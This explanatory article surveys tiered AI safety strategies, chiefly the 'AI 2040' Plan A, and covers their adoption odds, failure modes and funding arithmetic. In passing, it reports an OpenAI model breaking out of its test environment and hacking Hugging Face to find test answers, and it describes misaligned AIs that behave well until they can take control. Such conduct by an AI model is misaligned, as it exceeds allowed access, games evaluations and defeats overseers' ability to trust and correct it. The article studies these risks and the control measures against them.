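# AI safety plans that their own authors expect to fail: tiered strategies, their odds and their effects

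## What is a plan that its authors expect to fail?

AI safety researchers study how to build and govern artificial intelligence without causing a catastrophe. As well as technical research, they write strategy documents that set out what governments and AI companies should do over the coming years. In some of these documents, the authors recommend one course of action above the rest but say that it probably won't happen.

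The clearest case is *AI 2040*, a 90-page scenario subtitled *Plan A*, which the American nonprofit AI Futures Project released on 9 July 2026. Its six authors want the United States and China to slow AI development together, with each checking on the other. This would delay superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, from about 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the argument is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

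Plan A describes itself as a recommendation, not a prediction, though one "plausible enough to aim for". Less than three weeks after its release, one of its authors, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gave an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The host asked which part of the plan was least likely to happen. "Any sort of major deal with China seems unlikely", Kokotajlo answered, and he then named two more of the plan's main elements. The team spent most of a year on the plan, but puts the chance that governments adopt it, or something like it, at no more than one in five.

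### Why strategists want more time

Developers train an AI system rather than writing its goals line by line, so it may end up with goals they did not intend. Alignment is the work of making the system's goals match the intended ones. Safety strategists most fear a misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with unintended goals take control from humans. The idea became less abstract in 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its closed test environment and hacked a separate company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions.

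On this view, time is short because of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating its own research to far exceeding human ability. Once AI systems do the research, each improvement speeds up the next. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the scenario, reports estimates from Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, that takeoff lasts about a year if developers race at nearly full speed and about six years under the recommended deal.

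Competition keeps the period short. A company that stops to test its systems loses ground to its rivals, and a government that restrains its companies fears losing ground to another state. A country in the lead can give up some of that lead to be more cautious, but according to Kokotajlo this adds a few months at most. His team runs tabletop exercises in which people play presidents, chief executives and AIs. In one exercise, the players acting as AIs at several companies warned that they could not safely align their successors and advised a pause, but the players in charge of the companies told them to go faster.

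Kokotajlo expects alignment to take more than a year and is not sure that a decade would be enough. A few months would be enough if developers could simply test a system, find the fault and repair it. But he argues that some failures stay hidden, because a misaligned system that understands its situation can behave well until it no longer needs to. Developers may also have to stop and start over several times on the way to superintelligence.

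Any agreement to slow down needs something to count, and the usual choice is compute, the specialised chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI. Advanced chips are easier to track than software, which can cross a border in seconds, because they come from a handful of factories and most end up in buildings too large to hide. This makes verification possible, which means that parties can check whether the others are keeping the agreement without having to trust them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts verification at the centre of its proposal for a US–China-led coalition, because the parties lack that trust. The crudest method needs no new technology. Kokotajlo says inspectors could walk into a data centre today and feel whether the chips are cold. But chips that are switched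 off serve no customers, so strategists want monitoring devices that would let them keep running.

None of this makes governments willing to agree. In the AI Futures Project's sketches of how talks break down, the United States refuses to let China verify American compliance, and China leaves.

### Ideal plan, fallback, default path

A tiered plan is a published strategy that ranks several courses of action from the ideal to the last resort. The authors recommend the ideal plan if governments and companies will cooperate, and offer one or more fallbacks in case nobody adopts it. The default path is what the authors expect to happen if nobody acts on any of their recommendations. It differs from a fallback, which somebody has to choose and carry out.

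In *AI 2040*, the verified deal with China is the ideal plan, and an unrestrained race is the default path. Kokotajlo says a president might choose one of the courses in between outright, or turn to one after negotiations fail. *AI 2040* ranks the courses by how good its authors think each would be, not by how likely each is. The ranking also depends on facts that might change. If Kokotajlo became convinced that international deals could stay stable for decades, he might favor a complete halt over the managed slowdown he now recommends.

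### Three ways to fail

Non-adoption is the failure that the authors themselves expect. No government signs, and events follow a fallback or the default path.

Collapse comes later, when governments abandon a plan they have adopted. Kokotajlo's example is a war over Taiwan that has nothing to do with AI. The two sides stop showing each other their data centres, each suspects the other of racing, and both start racing again, with more chips than they had when they signed. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, cites as precedents the START treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which held for decades before they lapsed, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years.

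An agreement can also hold and still not prevent the harm. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely way for an adopted Plan A to go wrong is that regulators approve a system they wrongly believe is safe, probably in the early years, before they have learned the job. Counting all the ways the plan could fail, he gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with it in force.

Whether a plan has failed also depends on what counts as harm. His team has run about ten games that start by assuming a US–China understanding. One ended with aligned AIs and an American president who had made himself dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Someone worried only about a takeover by misaligned AIs would count that as a success.

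Distinguishing these failures is useful because they need different remedies. A better monitoring device does not make regulators more competent, and even excellent regulators cannot make a treaty work if nobody signs it.

### The arithmetic

Two numbers summarise a plan's prospects. Its adoption probability is the chance that governments or companies put the plan, or something close to it, into practice. Its conditional success is the chance of a good outcome given that they do. Multiplying them gives the figure of interest:

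chance of success through the plan = adoption probability × conditional success

A hypothetical plan with a 10% chance of adoption and a 70% chance of working once adopted has a 7% chance of success. In a hundred runs of history, governments would adopt it in about ten. Of those ten, suppose the plan succeeds in seven, the agreement collapses in two, and in one the agreement holds but the harm happens anyway. Ninety of the 93 failures are then failures of adoption, so doubling the chance of adoption would help more than perfecting the design. It would raise the chance of success to 14%, compared with 10% for a design that always works once adopted.

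The overall chance that things go well could be higher than 7%, because some of the other 93 runs may turn out well by another route.

Adoption usually requires several things to happen, which lowers its odds. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, an essay that criticises Google's safety plan, lists eight conditions and notes that the plan fails if any one of them does. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all eight would be only 43%. Kokotajlo called three elements of Plan A unlikely: the deal with China, a significant slowdown by the companies, and near-total openness about AI research. If each had a 30% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be less than 3%. The team's higher estimate makes sense only if the conditions tend to occur together. That seems reasonable, since a government frightened enough to bargain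 with its main rival would probably also be willing to restrain its own companies.

The essay's remedy is to replace "and" with "or" wherever possible, so that a plan can succeed by more than one route. Fallbacks can give a tiered plan these extra routes if they have a real chance of working.

### Forecasts, contingency plans and insincere offers

The AI Futures Project's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast, so events can prove it right or wrong. The absence of a US–China deal would not refute *AI 2040* in the same way, because its forecasts are conditional. It starts from a few recommendations and predicts what would follow from them. Kokotajlo admits that readers have trouble telling the recommendations from the predictions. In the scenario, for instance, the American government pays its own citizens a far larger dividend from AI wealth than it pays foreigners. He calls that mostly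 a prediction and would prefer a more equal split.

Planners also use scenarios that make no recommendations. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written to help British policymakers prepare for several possible futures, carries the notice "This is not a statement of policy."

An ordinary contingency plan also has tiers, but its authors expect each one to work when it is needed. A hospital expects the mains supply to work on most days and the generator to work on the others. In the tiered plans covered here, the top tier is unlikely to succeed from the start, and the authors may have little confidence in the fallbacks either.

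A government may also make an offer in order to have it refused, as historians have accused some governments of doing with disarmament proposals. Low odds alone do not show bad faith. The proposer's response to the obstacles is better evidence, since someone who hopes for a refusal has no reason to remove them. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project spent much of its effort working out terms that China could plausibly accept. Kokotajlo now wishes that the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first, because China would then take an American offer more seriously. He says that the team considered only measures it could at least imagine governments taking, and chose the best of these rather than the most likely.

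### Plans and playbooks

Some strategists doubt that the field needs a plan in this sense. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who writes about AI risk, proposed thinking in terms of a playbook instead. He thinks a plan suits situations, such as starting a company, in which doing nothing means almost certain failure and success requires hitting several targets that nobody would hit by accident. A playbook is a collection of moves, each of which helps a little if it goes somewhat well and a lot if it goes very well, even if people neglect the others. Karnofsky listed four: alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and security against the theft of AI models.

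The underlying disagreement is about how likely things are to go well by default. Karnofsky thought that humanity had a real chance of avoiding takeover even if the safety field grew little further, and that aligning AI of roughly human ability might be easy or extremely hard. If he is right, many partial improvements are worth making, and no single one has to succeed. Someone who thinks the default path is close to hopeless will find the same list of improvements too weak, as Karnofsky acknowledged, and will look for a plan that changes the whole course of events, even if it is unlikely to work.

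*AI 2040* combines the two. The deal at its centre is a plan in Karnofsky's sense, but the scenario also lists smaller measures for 2027, such as tracking AI chips and limiting the share of compute that companies spend on research. The authors would like the American government to take these measures with or without China. The formula above treats adoption as all or nothing, but a document like this one can have effects without being adopted.

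### Pull or waste

People who publish such plans hope for those effects. Alexander recalls Kokotajlo describing Plan A as a floor, meaning that a voter who hears a politician's AI proposal can ask whether it leads anywhere as good and demand better if it does not. Alexander adds the economist Milton Friedman's argument that real political change happens only in a crisis and goes to whoever has a plausible plan ready. SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040* quotes Kokotajlo hoping that people will adopt the plan's best ideas and discard the worst. On this hypothesis, governments end up closer to an ambitious proposal than they would have without it, even if they never accept the whole.

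The opposite hypothesis is that such plans damage their authors' credibility. Officials who learn that the authors expect failure may stop reading. They may also conclude that the authors do not understand politics, and then discount their advice on the modest measures that had a chance. The AI Futures Project has a reputation to lose. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, recommends the scenario partly because of its authors' forecasting record. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, came second among 413 entries in a 2025 contest on AI predictions. If this hypothesis is correct, publishing an ideal plan with a small chance of adoption makes the fallbacks less likely to be adopted.

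## Which AI safety plans are built this way, and what odds do their authors give?

Few strategists who rank their plans from the ideal down publish odds. The AI Futures Project is an exception. For most of the courses of action in *AI 2040*, its researchers estimate how likely governments are to take each one and how well it would turn out.

Thomas Larsen, who had founded the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, started the project and had the final say over its content. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo came up with many of the core ideas, Romeo Dean led the research on verification, and Brendan Halstead modelled how governments might build AI in secret. Lifland managed the work and wrote the supplement that compares the plans. Greenblatt is the sixth author.

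They wrote the plan as a story because they think most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when somebody tries to describe, year by year, how they would succeed. They call this test "scenario scrutiny". In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and security, Kokotajlo compared it to the war games that the Japanese navy held before the Battle of Midway. The officer playing the Americans hid a fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. His colleagues dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans didn't know about the attack. The Americans did know, and the real battle went much the same way as the game.

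The story starts with the American government following the authors' recommendations, so the test covers what would happen after adoption and gives little evidence of how likely adoption is.

### The deal with China

In the scenario, AI is the biggest issue of the 2028 presidential election. The data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget, and a transparency law from the year before has done little to slow the race. The candidates disagree about what to do, and the winner has to decide in 2029, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive.

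That date is Larsen's median estimate, and Kokotajlo expects faster progress. His median estimate is that companies will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of the 80,000 Hours interview. If he is right, there is an even chance that takeoff will have begun by the time the new president takes office.

The president proposes a deal, and China accepts. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that China might do so because its leaders have similar worries about social disruption and loss of control, and because China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

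The two governments begin by counting chips. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (a unit of compute based on Nvidia's H100 AI chip) and their suppliers declare the purchases. The threshold then drops to about 2,800. Analysts cannot trace about 1% of sales, but they later find half of the missing chips with the help of satellite images. Both governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward with the rest. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute.

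While the count goes on, companies stop training new models. They can still sell access to the models they have, because each country fits the other's data centres with devices that would reveal any training. Kokotajlo described another method to Lawfare, which is to limit how fast the chips in a data centre can exchange data. This makes training extremely inefficient but still allows the chips to run existing models for customers. Most of the world joins the deal by the end of 2029, and the members call themselves the Consortium.

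Research resumes in 2030 under four principles. The first is to buy time by slowing down whenever high confidence in safety requires it.

The second is total research transparency. Customers' conversations stay private, but companies train new models only in data centres where auditors from several countries log and publish what happens. Kokotajlo argues that anyone could then check whether a company was following the rules, so less would depend on a small regulator that might lack expertise or fall under the companies' influence. Outside scientists could investigate how a fault arose. It would also be hard to train a popular chatbot to secretly nudge voters towards its maker's preferred candidate.

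The third principle is to spread AI widely, so that no company or country has a monopoly. Kokotajlo thinks this follows from the first two, since slower progress and published methods let others catch up.

The fourth, reversibility, is meant to stop chips made during the deal from speeding up the race if the deal breaks down. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute would make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much would make it ten times as fast. The two governments therefore have switches that can destroy the new data centres. In case somebody sabotages the switches, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. The authors expect the owners to wreck their chips rather than lose them to the rival.

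Between 2030 and 2035, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, stopping when AI matches the top human experts in every field. Safety at this stage does not depend on the AIs being aligned. According to Alexander, they run in closed data centres with outside connections so slow that copying an AI out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Huge numbers of the AIs in these data centres work on alignment.

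By 2040, regulators trust the results enough to loosen the rules, and careful progress toward superintelligence resumes. People also hand the AIs so many institutions and so much equipment that they could no longer shut the AIs down, so a mistake at this point would be permanent. The 2040 date is partly a storytelling choice. Alexander writes that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that long.

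Even with the slowdown, the economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37.

### The other courses

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario's website arranges the alternatives by speed. The slowest is Plan S, for "shut it all down". Only Plan S and Plan A involve a deal with China. In Plan S, governments halt the development of more capable AI for at least a few years and ban research into better algorithms, while existing models stay in use. By the end of 2030, the halt covers 99% of the world's AI compute, and computer scientists regard AI research much as biologists regard human cloning.

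Plan S is a rival to Plan A rather than a fallback. In an online discussion of the scenario, a member of the AI Futures Project wrote that it "might even be better than Plan A". The team still prefers Plan A, mainly because it expects a halt to collapse within a decade or so, with less alignment research done by then. One reader of the AI Futures Project announcement noticed that chip factories keep expanding slowly during the halt, which would make any later race faster, and suggested cutting chip production instead.

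Under Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI programme to widen its own lead, then spends the lead on safety. The United States also merges the main American companies' staff, chips and algorithms into a single project that the president ultimately controls. The sabotage starts with cyberattacks and becomes physical, and by 2031 the president is under pressure to either hand control to the AIs or escalate towards war. The authors worry that a government might adopt the sabotage but skip the slowdown.

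Without a deal or sabotage, the United States can slow down only as much as its lead allows. Under Plan C, the government doesn't regulate, and the leading company gives up at least a month of its lead to work on safety. In the scenario, this pause soon ends. Competitors catch up, and the companies tell the president that they can use 20% of their compute for safety and still move faster than China.

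Plan C+ adds domestic regulation and slows the companies by at least two months. The team worked out some details the following month, in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which has four options:

- The government could order a temporary pause in improving the most capable models.
- It could require companies to spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. That would leave 5% for making models more capable.
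- As an alternative to those quotas, it could let companies use AI in their own research only if the model finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- It could cap the risk that each company creates, as estimated by outside assessors.

The team considers the cap the best of these if the government can run it competently. As an illustration, the team supposes that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% chance of AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three leading companies could then each run a risk of about 1% a month. By comparison, American aviation regulators allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

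Plan C+ cannot gain much time. The team estimates that if the United States halted completely, China would catch up in about a year. But China might also slow down after the United States did. Kokotajlo acknowledged to Lawfare that *AI 2040* does not include the option of one country slowing down first and hoping the other will follow.

Plan D is the default path. Companies race through takeoff at nearly full speed and devote a small share of their resources, at least 1%, to safety (anything less is Plan E). In early 2030 AI takes over all coding, and AI research goes five times as fast as in 2026. A year later research goes 10,000 times as fast as in 2026, and superintelligence has arrived.

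### The odds in *AI 2040*

Lifland's supplement, *Comparing Possible Plans*, puts numbers on these courses. The table gives them as Hamamoto reported them in October 2026.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Adoption probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | about 3 years with physical attacks, 2 with cyberattacks only | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
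| C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The adoption probabilities are ranges of estimates from five of the six authors, all except Halstead. The other figures are Lifland's medians and assume that somebody attempts the plan from early 2029. Takeoff here is the period from when AI can do all the coding to when it could take over. Plan S has no row, and the authors include its adoption probability under "Other".

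Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. The authors have also kept revising the scenario, so copies from different months differ. In Alexander's July introduction, the dividend that Americans receive from AI wealth reaches $1.6 million a year in 2035. By October, Hamamoto found a figure of about $1 million.

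Lifland's estimates imply that even if a takeover is avoided, the chance that the future falls short of great is about four in ten under Plan A and six in ten under Plan D. After loss of control, the authors most fear that a few people will use AI to seize power and that the race will start a world war. A slower takeoff in many countries is meant to reduce both risks.

Time doesn't explain all the differences in the table. Takeoff under Plan C is only about five weeks longer than under Plan D, yet the chance of avoiding a takeover is 15 percentage points higher. A company willing to give up part of its lead would probably be more careful in other ways too. Plans A and D differ much more in effort. Lifland estimates that Plan A would allow a million researcher-years of safety work, compared with 200 under Plan D.

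Multiplying the adoption probability by the chance of a great future gives roughly 1–6% for Plan A (the deal) and 2.5–5% for Plan D (the race). A great future is about as likely to come through the race as through the deal, because the race is so much more likely to happen. The same figures give a 19–38% chance of a race that ends in a takeover, compared with 1–4% for a deal that does. These results combine one author's estimates of success with five authors' estimates of adoption, so they are only a rough guide.

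The authors agree more about the deal (Plan A) than about the race (Plan D). Their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover range from 70% to 81% under Plan A, and from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt) under Plan D. By Kokotajlo's estimates, replacing the race with the deal would therefore reduce the chance of a takeover by at least 60 percentage points, compared with at most 26 by Greenblatt's.

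They are just as divided over Plan C. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a takeover at about 70%, Lifland and Dean at about half, Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20%. Lifland's figure in the table works out at 60%, which shows how rough these estimates are. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo gave a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A. That is lower than any of the authors' figures for a misaligned takeover, presumably because he doesn't count every takeover as a total catastrophe.

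When the scenario came out, all five thought the race was the course most likely to be adopted. Larsen gave it 50%, Kokotajlo and Dean 30%, Greenblatt 28% and Lifland 25%. The published figures for Plan A depend on the date and the wording. Rodriguez and Cox give 5–20%, but their estimate covers Plan A "or something like it", which is broader than the plan itself.

The Lawfare host, Kevin Frazier, said in August that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% after OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, and had cut his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo did not dispute this. If Frazier is right, Kokotajlo now thinks the deal (Plan A) is almost as likely as the race (Plan D). But his original 15% was already the authors' highest estimate for Plan A, and another author had given it only 3%.

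### Earlier versions of the same plans

The lettered plans are older than *AI 2040*, and their definitions have changed. Greenblatt (2025) described five. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the American government secures one to three years for safety, and under Plan C, a leading company has a lead of two to nine months to use. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company does what safety work it can with limited compute. Plan E involves almost no safety effort.

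Greenblatt put the risk of a takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. *AI 2040* gives its authors' estimates for Plan A, which are much higher, at 19–30%. Either Greenblatt has become more pessimistic about international cooperation, or the two sets of estimates measure different things.

Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at the research centre Constellation, used the letters differently again in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a 2025 guest post for the AI Futures Project. He gave "burn the lead" as another name for Plan B, in which the American government builds a lead of at least a year, sabotages projects that will not cooperate, and uses the time for alignment research. In *AI 2040* the phrase refers to Plan C, in which the government is hardly involved. Comparing odds between these documents therefore requires checking their definitions.

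Marsh gave no percentages but called Plan A the least likely of the four and Plans C and D the most likely. The post therefore aimed both to make Plan A more likely and to improve how governments and companies would carry out any of the plans. It recommended a register of AI chips and a ready-made kit for converting data centres so that they can run models but not train them. The American government could start on both without Chinese agreement, though they would matter most if a deal came later.

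### MIRI's four scenarios and draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, is more pessimistic about every course except a halt. In 2025, MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher published a research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* praises the agenda as the broadest plan yet published because it considers four possible futures and how each might still turn out well.

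Barnett and Scher favour the future they call Off Switch and Halt, in which governments first build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world, and later agree to use them. This is close to Plan S, but a government could support the first stage without having decided on the second.

In another of the four futures, the United States runs a national project to reach advanced AI first and control its development worldwide. In the Light-Touch future, governments leave companies mostly alone, as under Plan D. The last is a standoff in which countries slow each other down by sabotage or the threat of it. Plan B also relies on sabotage, but there the United States uses it to get ahead.

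The agenda lists research questions about each future, so it would be useful whichever one arrives. But Barnett and Scher consider the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in all three alternatives to a halt, which makes those alternatives poor fallbacks. The agenda treats them as situations that people may have to cope with. It gives no probabilities of adoption. It is written mainly for the American national security community and AI governance researchers, who would do the preparatory work, though only governments could order the halt.

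In November 2025, Scher and other MIRI researchers drafted the treaty that such a halt would need. It would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model, and would track chips to enforce the limit. Plan A would have companies publish their AI research, but the treaty would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify.

Scher and colleagues believe the treaty could prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but they write that the political will to do so does not yet exist. They don't put a percentage on this, and the draft has no second tier for governments that refuse. They acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, forgo some of the benefits of AI and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They think the treaty is worth these sacrifices because they consider a race to superintelligence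 more dangerous.

### Anthropic's two lists

Companies can publish tiered plans too. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. It committed that if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards in place, it would hold back its progress until it had better ones. This commitment did not depend on competitors doing the same.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy in two parts. The first covers what the company plans to do regardless of what others do, and the second recommends stronger measures for the whole AI industry. Anthropic argued that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe.

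The industry-wide recommendations are the ideal plan, and Anthropic's own measures are the fallback. Anthropic publishes no estimate of the chance that its competitors or governments will take up the recommendations. It can carry out the fallback itself. The AI Futures Project and MIRI cannot carry out any of their fallbacks, since neither governs a country nor trains leading models. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how strict the fallback is. When it decides that a safeguard makes sense only if everyone adopts it, it avoids the expense of adopting that safeguard alone. Outsiders have to judge whether one company could have done so.

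## When is an unlikely plan worth pushing?

When *AI 2040* came out, Greenblatt wrote that Plan A "isn't likely to happen, but pushing for something like this seems worthwhile", in a comment that *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reprints. Both claims can be true, because a campaign should be judged by how much it raises a plan's probability, not by the plan's starting odds. The benefit also depends on what a government would have done without the plan.

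### What one percentage point is worth

Suppose that events follow exactly one of the courses in *AI 2040*, and call the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover "survival". To get overall survival, multiply each course's adoption probability by survival under that course, then add up the results. Moving probability from one course to another changes the total by:

gain = probability moved × (survival under the new course − survival under the old one)

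Lifland's rough estimates illustrate the formula. He puts the chance of survival at 72% under Plan A (the deal), 45% under Plan C+ (domestic regulation) and 25% under Plan D (the race). Moving one percentage point of probability from the race to the deal therefore adds 0.47 points to the chance of survival, while moving it from domestic regulation to the deal adds only 0.27. So persuading officials who would otherwise have regulated American companies achieves little more than half as much as persuading officials who would have let the race continue.

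The formula doesn't include the plan's starting probability, so raising the deal's chances from 3% to 5% is worth exactly as much as raising them from 13% to 15%, though it may well be harder. Suppose a campaign multiplies the odds of adoption (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by 1.5. A plan that starts at 3% rises to 4.4%, and one that starts at 15% rises to about 21%. If all the added probability comes from the probability of the race, the campaign adds 0.7 points of survival in the first case and 2.8 in the second. The authors' estimates for Plan A ranged from 3% to 15%, so they could agree on everything else and still differ fourfold on the campaign's value.

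Campaigns can also do damage. Promoting the deal might move one point from the race to the deal, but also convince some officials that any AI regulation is the first step towards a treaty with China, moving three points from domestic regulation to the race. Each of those three points would lower the chance of survival by 0.20 points, and the campaign would lower it by 0.13 points overall.

The main alternative to promoting the deal is to make the race less dangerous, for example by developing safety techniques that a company could apply in a hurry. If the race has a 25% chance of happening and the new techniques raise the chance of surviving it from 25% to 30%, the overall chance of survival rises by 1.25 percentage points. To match that, a campaign would have to make the race about 2.7 percentage points less likely and the deal more likely by the same amount.

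This comparison changes a lot with the inputs. At Larsen's estimate of a 50% chance that the race happens, the same techniques are worth 2.5 points, and the campaign has to move 5.3 points to match them. If the campaign draws its support from domestic regulation, it has to move 4.6 points even with the race at 25%. The chance of avoiding a takeover under the race matters too. Kokotajlo gave the race a 30% chance of happening and only a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover, so by his estimates the campaign would have to move at most 2.5 points to match a five-point improvement in survival under the race. Greenblatt gave the race a 28% chance of happening but a 55% chance of avoiding a takeover, so by his estimates the campaign would have to move at least 5.4 points. He therefore has less reason than Kokotajlo to prefer campaigning to technical work, and he is chief scientist at Redwood Research,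 which develops safety techniques that companies could use without any deal.

All of these figures probably overstate the campaign's benefit somewhat. Lifland's 72% describes a typical Plan A, but a campaign changes a government's decision only in close cases, where the government barely agrees to the deal. Such a government might carry out the deal badly. If it had refused, it might also have been more careful than the typical government that lets companies race. Both effects would narrow the gap between agreeing and refusing.

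### Dividing effort between tiers

Few people have to choose a single tier. A funder can split a budget between preparing for a treaty, for domestic regulation and for a race, and then has to decide how much each should get.

The answer depends on how quickly returns to spending diminish. A common assumption is that they are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of spending on a tier adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of survival if that tier is adopted. This number is the tier's responsiveness. The expected benefit of an extra dollar is then proportional to adoption probability × responsiveness ÷ current spending, so it falls as spending on the tier grows. The best split makes spending on each tier proportional to adoption probability × responsiveness. An extra dollar then does equal good in every tier, so the funder can't gain by moving money between them.

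Here is an invented example with three tiers:

| Tier | Adoption probability | Points of survival per doubling of spending | Product | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal plan: treaty | 10% | 6 | 0.6 | 25% |
| Fallback: domestic regulation | 30% | 4 | 1.2 | 50% |
| Last resort: safety work during a race | 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 25% |

The race is six times as likely as the treaty, but the two get equal funding. This is because money spent preparing for the treaty does six times as much good if the treaty happens as money spent preparing for the race does if the race happens. If the treaty's chances fell to 5% and the race's rose to 65%, the treaty's share of the funding would drop to 14%.

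Giving each tier a third of the budget lowers the chance of survival by only 0.2 points compared with the best split. Putting 90% into the treaty and 5% into each of the others lowers it by 4.3 points. A funder who is unsure of the probabilities can therefore do fairly well by avoiding extreme splits.

Logarithmic returns are an assumption, and some work doesn't fit it. For example, a half-built verification system may be unable to verify anything. If a tier needs a minimum amount of money before it produces anything useful, a small funder should either pay the whole minimum or leave that tier alone. The shares in the table are also for the whole field, so a single organisation should consider what others are doing. If most of the field is already preparing for a race, its best contribution may be to work only on the treaty.

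### More than one way to succeed

Marius Hobbhahn, who researches deceptive behaviour in AI systems, wrote that he first thought Plan A was unrealistic because too many unlikely things had to go right. He then decided that the problem was really hard and that this was the best plan available. Tyler John replied that he had had the same first reaction and still wanted more nimble plans, though he was also helping to build the verification technology.

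A plan with several independent routes to success can be likely to work even if each route will probably fail. If there are three routes and each has a 30% chance, there is about a 66% chance that at least one works.

In practice, fallback plans are rarely independent. Plans A, B and C+ all need an American government that takes AI seriously and can carry out a difficult policy, so all three fail if the government is indifferent or incompetent. A strategist who wants to guard against this needs at least one plan that doesn't depend on the government, such as safety work inside AI companies.

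One plan can also lead to another. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, because he expects people and AIs working together on alignment to converge on wrong answers. But he thinks attempting it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, the shutdown, which he thinks has a chance. He sees much of Plan A's value in that possible switch, which Lifland's 72% does not measure.

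Some measures help under several plans, and their benefits add up. Suppose a monitoring device would raise the chance of survival by 6 points under the deal and do nothing otherwise. If the deal has a 10% chance, the device is worth 0.6 points. Suppose also that legal protection for whistleblowers would add one point under each of the deal, domestic regulation and the race, which have a combined chance of 65%. The protection is worth 0.65 points, slightly more than the device. The device might still be worth more if a working prototype made governments more willing to sign, since moving one point of probability from the race to the deal would add another 0.47 points.

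Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours a wish list that includes both kinds of work. He wants engineers to build verification devices and privacy-preserving auditing tools, which matter most under a deal. He wants policy specialists to pursue whistleblower protections and more AI expertise in government, which would be useful under almost any plan. He expects that even if people succeed, they will do so by muddling through, but he thinks their chances depend on how well they have prepared. He points out that armies still need to plan their offensives even though no war goes according to plan.

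Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, applies the same reasoning to the more basic question of whether superintelligence is coming by about 2030 or AI will turn out to be a normal technology. He doesn't know which to expect, so he favours defensive work that is worth doing in both cases, such as secure hardware and protection against pandemics. Mowshowitz agrees that this work is good but thinks it would be far from enough if superintelligence did arrive.

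Buterin also suggests a way to push for a slowdown without first settling how likely the danger is. Supporters and opponents could agree on a list of triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, and commit to becoming much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occurred by a certain date. Both sides could accept this because supporters expect the triggers to occur and opponents don't. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honour it, given how often people have ignored supposed red lines.

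### Professor Procrastinate

So far the question has been which efforts do the most good. An older philosophical question is whether to recommend the best course to someone who will not follow it through.

*Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) made the question famous with the case of Professor Procrastinate. As *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung, 2019) describes it, the professor is invited to review a book and is the best person for the job. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, which he is fully able to do. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and nobody will review the book, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, somebody less qualified will write the review.

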